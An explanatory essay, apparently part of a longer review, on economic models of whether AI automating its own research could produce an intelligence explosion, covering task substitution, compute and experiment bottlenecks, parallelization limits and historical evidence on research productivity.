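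The most important assumption is that people can find every idea and agents can't. It causes the return to the old pace, and it matters less as the agents' reach grows. In the table, only the reach varies, and the other numbers are the same as in the example.

| Agent's reach | Units of effort worth spending on the agent | Units of human effort this replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 22 |
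| 99% | 6.8 | 45 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If an agent can find everything that people can, it never makes sense to switch back. In the example, research then moves ten times as fast for the same effort, and it stays that fast unless something other than a shortage of ideas holds it back, such as the time and computing power that experiments need.

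## Why more capable AI can raise the maximum without raising the pace

Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is plentiful, so progress depends on which ideas the agents can find. But a company has a limited number of chips, and if AI takes over more kinds of work, the same chips have to do all of it. In Tadepalli's October 2026 model of this constraint, a new AI system can greatly raise the most that research could ever produce while adding nothing to what it produces now.

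Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of which people can do. Capability (α) is the share of these tasks that AI can also do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a fixed amount of hardware. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately for less money.

### How well one task can stand in for another

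A company can't ignore the research tasks AI can't do, because tasks don't fully replace one another. A thousand well-written programs, for example, don't make up for a badly chosen experiment. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If one task becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, the cheapest plan uses about σ per cent less of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and the scarcest one limits total output. Tadepalli considers only values below 1, at which no amount of work on some tasks can fully replace the others.

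Suppose AI labour were unlimited, so that AI finished its share of the tasks at once and for nothing. The company's L human researchers could then all work on what remained, and the most research they could produce would be:

maximum = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, halving the share of tasks that only people can do doubles the maximum, because each of those tasks gets twice as many people. If σ is higher, the maximum more than doubles, because those tasks are also a smaller part of research and the abundant work on other tasks partly makes up for their scarcity. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving the human-only share raises the maximum 5.9-fold.

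The table gives the maximum for 100 human researchers, in researcher-equivalents, across the range of σ that Tadepalli considers.

| σ | AI can do 80% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6,200 | 36,650 |
| 0.83 | 1.3 million | 76 million |

Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers. The value 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Other economists have used values from 0.5 to 0.67. Even within that range, the maximum at 90 per cent varies about elevenfold.

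### More tasks for the same chips

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 400 more. AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, and σ is 0.61. If the AI systems do those tasks and the people do the rest, every task gets the same amount of work, and the company produces as much research as 500 human researchers would.

Suppose a new system can do 90 per cent of the tasks but does no more work per chip. The maximum rises from about 6,200 to about 36,650. But the company's AI labour is still only 400, and that labour now has to cover more tasks. If all 100 people moved to the remaining 10 per cent, those tasks would get more attention than they need and the others too little, and output would fall to about 474. The company does better by keeping 50 people on tasks that AI could do. Every task then gets as much attention as before, and output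 stays at 500.

Output can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. Greater capability helps only until AI's share of the tasks matches its share of the labour, which is 80 per cent in this example. Raising α from 50 to 80 per cent would have increased output from about 345 to 500. Beyond that point, research effort stays constant while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls.

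Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth. A more capable system can do the work of more professions, but only greater efficiency increases the number of AI researchers that a fixed number of chips can run.

### More labour for the same tasks

Efficiency can't sustain the speed-up alone either. The table shows what happens in the same company when its AI labour grows.

| AI labour, in researcher-equivalents | Output if AI can do 80% of tasks | Output if AI can do 90% of tasks |
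|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 4,000 | 2,240 | 3,530 |
| 40,000 | 4,600 | 14,700 |
| 400,000 | 5,760 | 28,200 |
| Unlimited | 6,200 | 36,650 |

If AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, the first tenfold increase in AI labour raises output 4.5-fold. The next tenfold increase roughly doubles it, and the one after that adds only a quarter. By then the tasks that only people can do are almost the only limit on output. For example, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

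The top row also shows why a capability gain that looks worthless today can be valuable later. AI that can do 90 per cent of the tasks produces no more research than AI that can do 80 per cent when AI labour is 400, but more than three times as much when it is 40,000.

Some historical evidence suggests that improving machines without giving them new tasks adds little to productivity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimated how productivity in US private business would have grown if machines had improved as fast as they did but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. About 87 per cent of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is preliminary and depends on a list of automated tasks that they compiled by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". It also describes the whole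 economy, where machines were improving while they spread to new tasks. It therefore supports Tadepalli's point about efficiency alone but doesn't test the point about capability alone.

### The two conditions

To find out whether research would keep accelerating, Tadepalli puts this account of research effort into Jones's equation and lets both capability and efficiency rise with the level of progress. Each time the level rises by 1 per cent, AI labour per chip rises by η (eta) per cent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. With λ and β as before, this gives two measures of returns:

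efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Efficiency returns are how many times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They are the returns parameter r, applied to the cost of running AI systems instead of training them. Capability returns are how many times the maximum doubles for the same doubling of effort.

With computing hardware and the number of people fixed, acceleration sustains itself only if capability returns and efficiency returns are both above 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort then produces more than enough progress to drive the next doubling. Since research output can't exceed either the total labour supply or the maximum, the smaller of the two returns determines how growth behaves in the long run. If capability returns were 3.45 and efficiency returns 0.9, progress would eventually slow down just as it would if both were 0.9.

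The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, but acceleration is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough. Charles Jones and Tonetti are more pessimistic about the economy as a whole. When they project historical patterns of automation forward, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaved like the computer industry, growth would explode, but not until around 2060, when machines took over the last tasks holding it back.

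### How Tadepalli estimated the returns

Nobody can measure the level of AI technology directly, so neither η nor μ has a natural unit. Tadepalli therefore estimates both returns as ratios of growth rates, which is how r is usually estimated.

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times for every 1.24 doublings of staff, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

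The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After an adjustment for better hardware, this implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Two estimates from the training of language models and image classifiers are a little lower. The fourth, which includes only improvements that help equally at every scale, is just 2.6-fold over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 based on the price estimate alone, but about 0.1 based on the fourth alone, in which case the feedback loop would die out quickly.

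Capability was harder to estimate, because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli therefore sorted tasks by length. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. In a software intelligence explosion, that computing power would stay fixed.

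The next step was to work out how much research a longer horizon automates. In 96 tasks that people had completed under METR's supervision, long tasks accounted for most of the hours. Beyond a task length of four hours, the total hours fell at a fairly regular rate as tasks got longer. If that pattern continues, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then shrink the human-only share by about two thirds a year, which raises the maximum roughly 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. Dividing this by 1.24 doublings of staff gives capability returns of about 3.45.

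Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

In 37 per cent of the simulations only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 per cent only efficiency did. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how wide the ranges are, and the evidence behind them is thin. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving affects the result most. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

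The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is also uncertain. The median across the simulations is only 2.01, because the plausible ranges for σ and for the pattern of task lengths extend much further below Tadepalli's central values than above them. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the estimate relies on the pattern of task lengths continuing to projects that last weeks or months, which include much important research. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

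Measuring the automated share directly would be better. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If that share were α, the rise would have slightly more than doubled the maximum. Another 25 percentage points would nearly triple it, and the 25 after that would raise it about sixfold. So even a rapid rise in the automated share may have little effect at first and a much larger one later, if AI labour keeps up.

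### What the model leaves out

In Tadepalli's model, computing power is used only to run AI researchers. The model doesn't include the chips needed to train new systems and test ideas. This is its most serious omission, because a company could have millions of AI researchers and still have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli describes the model as an account of what AI labour can contribute, and leaves the division of chips among these uses to later work.

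Counting computing power for experiments as well as staff raises the estimated growth in research effort from about 2.4-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Estimated efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold, while capability returns stay well above it.

The model's measure of capability also omits tasks that people cannot already do, which could make the model too pessimistic. An AI system with better judgement than any person about which experiments to run would count only as more efficient at choosing experiments, and Tadepalli assumes that greater quantity could achieve the same result. Tadepalli criticised the same assumption in the standard model, where enough first-year students can replace a brilliant researcher. The assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but it is probably hardest to accept for the task of choosing a research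 direction.

The smooth fall in the human-only share is also an assumption. Some tasks may stay with people for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a company wanting a person to approve a risky training run. If 1 per cent of tasks always needed people, the maximum for 100 researchers would stop rising at about 13 million researcher-equivalents when σ is 0.61, but at 10,000 when σ is 0. A permanent bottleneck would end the acceleration in both cases, but in the first, research would already have changed greatly by then.

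Chan and colleagues conclude from related models that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but they say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the overall effect of one generation's gain in capability on research productivity, so it doesn't need to list those tasks. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise productivity by at least 15 per cent. The estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent, although it has been rising. Both numbers are rough, and neither would reflect a bottleneck that AI systems haven't yet reached.

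### The marginal returns to intelligence

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of Jones's equation) studies a similar problem for research in general. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget instead of a fixed stock of chips, and divides the money between people and machines to make the fastest progress. He borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wondered how much being smarter helps with different kinds of work.

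According to Benjamin Jones, a small improvement in machines' productivity at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by the size of the improvement times the machines' share of the research budget. In the United States, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so a 1 per cent improvement would speed up progress by about a third of 1 per cent. This figure probably overstates AI's part, since the third includes buildings, materials and laboratory equipment.

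The return then falls as machines get better, because they take up less of the budget and the remaining tasks take up more. Benjamin Jones measures bottlenecks with a number θ (theta), which equals (σ−1)/σ. His usual value of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5, which means slightly stronger bottlenecks than Tadepalli's 0.61. The table shows the initial speed-up if machines start with a third of the budget.

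| Productivity of machines at their current tasks | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 1.7 times as fast |
| 100 times as high | 2.0 times as fast |
| Infinite | 2.25 times as fast |

Widening the range of tasks that machines do has far more potential. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could go up to 4 times as fast. The limit would be 9 times if they took over half, and 225 times if they took over 90 per cent. These limits follow the same rule as Tadepalli's maximum, in which halving the share of tasks that only people do quadruples the possible output when σ is 0.5.

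Both models also show that taking over tasks isn't enough to speed up research. Benjamin Jones finds that if machines cost about as much as people for the same work, giving them every remaining task brings no speed-up. AI labour is scarce in Tadepalli's model because the supply of chips is fixed, and in Jones's because it is expensive.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones (2026) described AlphaFold's prediction of protein shapes as a huge achievement that won't make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times as fast. Researchers first have to identify a mutation that drives the cancer. They then need to know more than the shape of the protein involved, because chemical changes to the protein after the cell makes it also affect how it behaves. They have to find a compound that blocks the protein's harmful activity without serious side effects, then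 test it in cells, animals and people. Predicting the protein's shape instantly would leave most of these steps as slow as before.

Jones illustrates this with the harmonic average, which gives more weight to the smallest numbers. Suppose AI makes half the tasks in drug discovery instant and free, while the laboratory does the other half as before. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so research goes only twice as fast. But the laboratory could move the people and money it saved to the remaining tasks. If they were equally useful there, the pace would double again, to four times the original. In drug discovery they might not be, since a chemist can't make a clinical trial finish sooner.

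It is uncertain how strong the bottlenecks are. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied hundreds of fields of science and invention and found a typical θ of about −1. But they compared teams of people with different abilities, not people with machines, so the figure might not apply to AI. Jones's other evidence is that statistical software does calculations in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced correspondingly faster. That seems right, although he admits that nobody knows how to measure progress in economics.

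The share of tasks left to people may not keep shrinking, either. In a comment on Tadepalli's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points to particle physics, where computers hugely improved some important tasks but people still do a large share of the research. One reason is that new tools can create new work for people, such as deciding what to do with results that nobody could produce before. Tadepalli's model can't represent this new work because its set of tasks is fixed.

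Benjamin Jones expects AI to have its largest effects in fields where nearly all the work is thinking or happens on a computer, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research mostly belongs in this group. Drug discovery has more tasks that only people can do, but AI research still depends on experiments that run on large numbers of chips for days or months.

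## Limits on how fast research can go, however able the researchers

A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many cars, because it can open a second factory just like the first. But if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery twice, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

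Jones's equation accounts for some duplicated work through λ, but it sets no limit on the pace. If λ is 0.6, having 100,000 times as many researchers makes research go a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. In the robot factory described earlier, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in the next ten minutes.

### How much research can happen at once

Trammell proposes that effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can put to use at once. Such tools include simulators that let engineers test many changes to a production line together, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If today's tools let only 1,000 researchers work usefully on a problem at once, another million would add nothing until the tools improve.

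Trammell thinks this limit has rarely mattered, because most fields have been short of researchers. It could matter a great deal if AI supplies millions of them. Suppose, as before, that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that the field then needs 1.5 times as much effective effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The outcome then depends on how quickly the tools improve.

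| Rise in usable labour per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 75% | Explosion, as in the usual model |
| 1.7 times | 88% | Slower explosion |
| 1.5 times | 100% | Steady exponential growth |

If the first doubling takes six months, the level reaches infinity after two years in the first row and after four and a quarter years in the second. In the third row it never does, though automation may still have raised the growth rate at the start. The returns parameter r is about 1.7 in all three rows, so estimating r wouldn't show which row applies. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the tools improve.

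However many chips a company has, it can't try every possible AI system at once and keep the best. Trammell considers a system with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and supposes that each can only be 0 or 1. Such a system has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and storing them all with today's technology would take a cube more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres wide. Researchers therefore have to try a few versions, learn from the results and choose again, and each choice has to wait for the results before it.

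A single experiment can also contain steps that have to happen in order. Training adjusts an AI system many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that some problems, including some in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, are "inherently serial". If such steps take up a tenth of an experiment's running time, even unlimited chips of the same speed can make it at most ten times as fast. Faster chips could shorten it further.

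The need to coordinate also limits how fast researchers can work. Coordination should be easier for AI systems, because new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and results. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when machines replace people, but he expects a limit to remain. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

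Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on how many systems there are, for example if each system were better at judging which experiments to run. For these reasons, Trammell doesn't claim that the limit will prevent an explosion, or even delay one.

### How short a round of improvement can get

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. Ord points out that improvements arrive in rounds, each lasting one generation time. He compares this to the howl that builds up when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which is short enough to ignore, but a round of AI research can take months.

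Suppose each round of research raises the level of a technology by 50 per cent. For three years the field completes one round a year. Then AI cuts each round to one month, and nobody can shorten it further.

| Years since the start | Rounds completed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 440 |
| 5 | 27 | 57,000 |
| 6 | 39 | 7.4 million |

The field used to grow 1.5-fold a year and now grows 130-fold. This is still steady exponential growth, with the level doubling every 1.7 months. If the gains per round grew, the growth rate would keep rising, but the level would still be finite at every date, because the field would complete only 12 rounds a year even if every gain were a thousand times the last.

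The level can reach infinity only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. They do in Solomonoff's example, where each round takes half as long as the last, but the tenth round would last about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. If each round instead takes 12 months divided by its number (12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds still shrink toward zero, but their total length has no limit, so the level never becomes infinite.

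Ord proves that the level becomes infinite by a definite date only if all the rounds together take a finite time and their gains add up without limit. The gains can shrink, provided they don't shrink too fast. Whether the level becomes infinite therefore depends much more on how short the rounds get than on how much each one achieves.

A minimum round length may not be very reassuring in practice. Davidson's middle estimate was that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. If each round improved software by 50 per cent, this would take 74 rounds, which is 74 years at one round a year but only about six years at one a month. The field could therefore reach its ceiling within a decade without its growth heading toward infinity.

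The length of a round depends on what researchers are trying to improve. Ord gives seconds for the software around a finished AI model, months for a new main training run, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips. He expects the shortest rounds to run out of improvements quickly, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

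*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar argument about computing power. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. The result is a growth spurt that ends when the other process accounts for nearly all the computing power used.

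For AI research, the most important wait is probably the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Their calculation of an intelligence explosion leaves out this delay. In it, progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start, so software would double in efficiency about every two weeks. If each new generation of AI still needed a three-month training run, it would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last one to maintain that pace.

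Companies could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing system after its main training run instead of starting again. More efficient training would also help, because an equally good system would take less time to train. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company has to choose between halving the length of the run and using the full three months to train a better system, or settle for some of each. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these delays will slow progress, or how far companies can avoid them.

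The course that Ord finds plausible has four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Growth of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter | The growth rate rises |
| 2 | Rounds reach their minimum length | Exponential, at a much faster pace |
| 3 | The level approaches one of the ceilings on Ord's list | Growth slows and then stops |

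During phase 1, a rising growth rate is weak evidence about what comes next. If the monthly growth rate rose by 10 percentage points every month, from 10 per cent to 20, then 30 and so on, the level would still never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would give some warning of when phase 1 might end.

He doesn't think the process is safe just because it can't become infinitely fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, the world would still get a decade of AI progress every year.

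### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If AI supplies millions of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets very little computing power for experiments. More thinking might make up for this, because researchers could design better experiments and skip those likely to fail. But it might not help much, because somebody eventually has to test each idea on a large system.

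In Tadepalli's model, σ measured how well one research task could substitute for another. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well mental labour can substitute for computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table shows how much the answer matters if the two inputs start out equally important and labour then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same.

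| σ | Rise in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

If σ is above 1, labour can keep replacing computing power, and an explosion requires only that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, effective effort approaches a limit however much labour there is. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could start one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

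They estimated σ with two models. The first counts all the computing power that a company uses for research. The second counts how many experiments it can run near the size of its largest AI system:

near-frontier experiments = x × (computing power for research ÷ computing power for training)

Here x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. In this model, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can run. If they make computing ten times as productive, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but its largest system also becomes ten times as large in effect, so the experiments have to grow too.

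Whitfill and Wu fitted both models to figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as it would if they were replacing labour with computing power. The first model gives a σ of 2.58.

But the largest AI systems also grew very quickly, so the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Seen this way, the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The second model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

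So the same figures imply that a shortage of chips would almost certainly prevent a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to get bigger as AI systems do, but need not prevent one if they don't. The uncertainty Whitfill and Wu give for their data is too small to move either estimate across 1.

Both models are open to doubt. If total computing power were the right measure, the first estimate should have stayed about the same when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of the largest systems, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But the second model relies more heavily on their weakest data. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If the true ratio changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate could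 be badly wrong.

Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10 per cent. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. Surveying managers, or running an experiment that gives research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, could provide better evidence.

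AI might also ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. In the second model, if researchers could get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and think further research could plausibly improve these predictions. But some ideas work only in large systems, and small experiments could miss them.

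*TasteVal* (2026) provides some evidence that thinking can replace experiments. The longer Claude Opus 5 thought, the more it got out of the same computing power for experiments. In one version of the test, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. These results are evidence against a σ of zero, at least for the tasks in the test, but they don't show what would happen with experiments near the size of the largest AI systems.

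The weaker agents may not be limited by a shortage of computing power. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on more powerful chips. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, so the upgrade brought no clear benefit. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its poor experimental design. More capable agents could still be limited by a shortage of chips, because they would have more experiments worth running.

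For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers thought engineers could overcome the shortage of computing power, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

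Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce plenty of both. If they are right, experiments become more important as ideas become easier to produce, because running an experiment is the most reliable way to find out which ideas are good. These counts cover only what came up in conversation, so we can't tell from them how many of the 25 would have agreed if asked directly. The interviews also took place before most of the progress in AI agents described earlier.

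The concern about data has some support. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. AI systems can produce their own training data in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory experiments.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

AI researchers can often shorten an experiment by using faster chips or a smaller system, but in medicine the length of an experiment may depend on the human body. Under international guidelines, companies should follow at least 100 patients for a full year when they test a drug for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening. Researchers can't make those observations any faster, however intelligent they are.

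Suppose a drug of this kind takes ten years to develop, with four years of laboratory work and six years of trials and approval. If AI does the laboratory work instantly, development takes six years and is 1.7 times as fast. If AI also removes every delay in trials and approval except the year of treatment, development takes one year and is ten times as fast. It can't become any faster unless regulators accept a shorter trial. The real minimum is probably longer than a year, because doctors usually test a drug on a few people before they give it to many.

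A drug trial that takes a year limits how soon any one drug can arrive, but not how many can arrive together. With enough patients and money, companies could run 1,000 trials side by side and have 1,000 results after a year. But if each new drug depends on the results of the last trial, five improvements in a row take at least five years. AI could therefore produce far more drugs a year and still be slow to solve a problem that takes many steps.

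Better researchers might find ways to avoid some of the waiting. Trials of drugs for high blood pressure can measure blood pressure after a few weeks instead of counting strokes over several years. AI might discover early signs like this for other diseases. But to confirm that a new sign predicts a disease, researchers have to follow patients long enough to see who develops it. This long wait is necessary at least once, and later trials can then be much shorter.

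Chan and colleagues say that even AI systems better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations take time. Governments can change regulations, and robots might build supply chains faster, but experiments on a slow disease would still have to wait for it to develop. AI software could therefore improve faster than medicine for years.

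## What past research fields show

Many fields multiplied their research effort long before AI could do research, and some ran into limits. Their records show whether progress sped up with the extra effort, and whether any limits were within reach of human researchers or far beyond them.

### More researchers, steady progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the percentage by which a technology improved in a year, divided by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio would stay constant if every researcher always added the same percentage. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so money spent on laboratory equipment also counts as researchers.

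Research productivity fell in almost every case studied. The table shows three of the cases, with a rough estimate of the returns parameter r in the last column.

| Field | Rise in research effort | Growth of the level | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Steady at about 35% a year | About 5 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on what counts as crop research | Steady at about 1% a year | 0.1 to 0.2 |
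| Productivity of the US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Slowed by nearly half | About 0.3 |

These figures show that output per researcher did not stay constant. If it had, 18 times as many chip researchers would have raised the growth rate from 35 per cent a year to more than 600 per cent. But the figures for chips and soybeans fit steady returns well, since both fields improved at a constant rate while their research effort grew exponentially.

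Falling research productivity is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could accelerate a field. It fell 18-fold in chips, yet chips have by far the highest r in the table, while soybean research had much worse returns. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity fell so quickly in chips because the industry added researchers so quickly, not because new ideas were unusually hard to find.

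None of these fields stopped at a limit on human ability. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, however clever their designers are, and human engineers managed more than 20 doublings before the trend began to slow. The share of sunlight a plant can turn into food limits crop yields, and average yields are still well below that limit. Nobody knows where the limit for a whole economy would be.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the measure because it compares percentage growth with the absolute number of researchers. Measured by transistors added per chip, each chip researcher was roughly 160,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, replies that a discovery typically shrinks transistors by some percentage, whether a chip holds a hundred of them or a million. The dispute doesn't affect r, which compares doublings with doublings.

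Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to the figures for the whole economy. Those figures use total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and equipment. They think nobody should use it to measure innovation. It can fall in a recession, for example, even though people haven't forgotten how to make anything. This is a good reason to distrust the r of 0.3, but it doesn't affect the results for transistors and crops. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews these results with other evidence and also describes improvements taking more and more research effort across varied fields.

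### Is this what we should expect?

Scott Alexander argued in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, on Slate Star Codex, that these results shouldn't surprise anyone. At a conference he attended about an early version of the paper, people offered three explanations. Growing fields may recruit weaker researchers, because the most gifted people would have joined anyway. Universities may have become worse places to do research, with long postdoctoral jobs and constant grant applications. Or researchers may have used up the easy ideas. For example, a man discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century by experimenting with his own urine, while discovering element 117 took an international team, a rare isotope from Tennessee and several Russian laboratories.

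Alexander favours the last explanation, because the alternatives have absurd consequences. If economic growth rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the United States would now grow by about 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. Alexander guesses that ancient Greece had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet he doubts that we make a thousand times as many great discoveries. Weaker recruits can't explain this, since a larger population should also contain more geniuses. Marathon records show the same pattern, which bad universities can't explain. He concludes that we should expect steady progress from exponentially growing effort by default.

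Alexander's examples are persuasive evidence that output per researcher is not constant. They are weaker evidence for steady returns, because progress would also fail to keep pace with effort in a field that was slowly approaching a ceiling. Comparisons of great discoveries also depend on hindsight, which tends to favour older ones. He admits that he has argued for a pattern without explaining why it holds.

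How much AI would help depends on which explanation is right. If only the most gifted people make progress, millions of AI researchers of average ability would add little, but a few that were better than any person might add a lot. If universities waste researchers' time, AI researchers that never apply for grants could bring a one-time jump in progress. If the easy ideas are gone, AI will face the same hard ideas people do, and the result will depend on r and on how much effort AI adds.

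Someone at the conference objected that research effort can't grow exponentially forever, since everyone would eventually be a researcher. Alexander replied that people who predict the end of long, straight trends have a very bad record, and that AI might supply the researchers. But in Jones's equation, the trend is straight only because effort grows at a steady rate. If AI made effort grow ten times as fast, the trend should bend upward. In the three cases above, effort grew by less than 10 per cent a year, so they can't show what a surge in effort would do.

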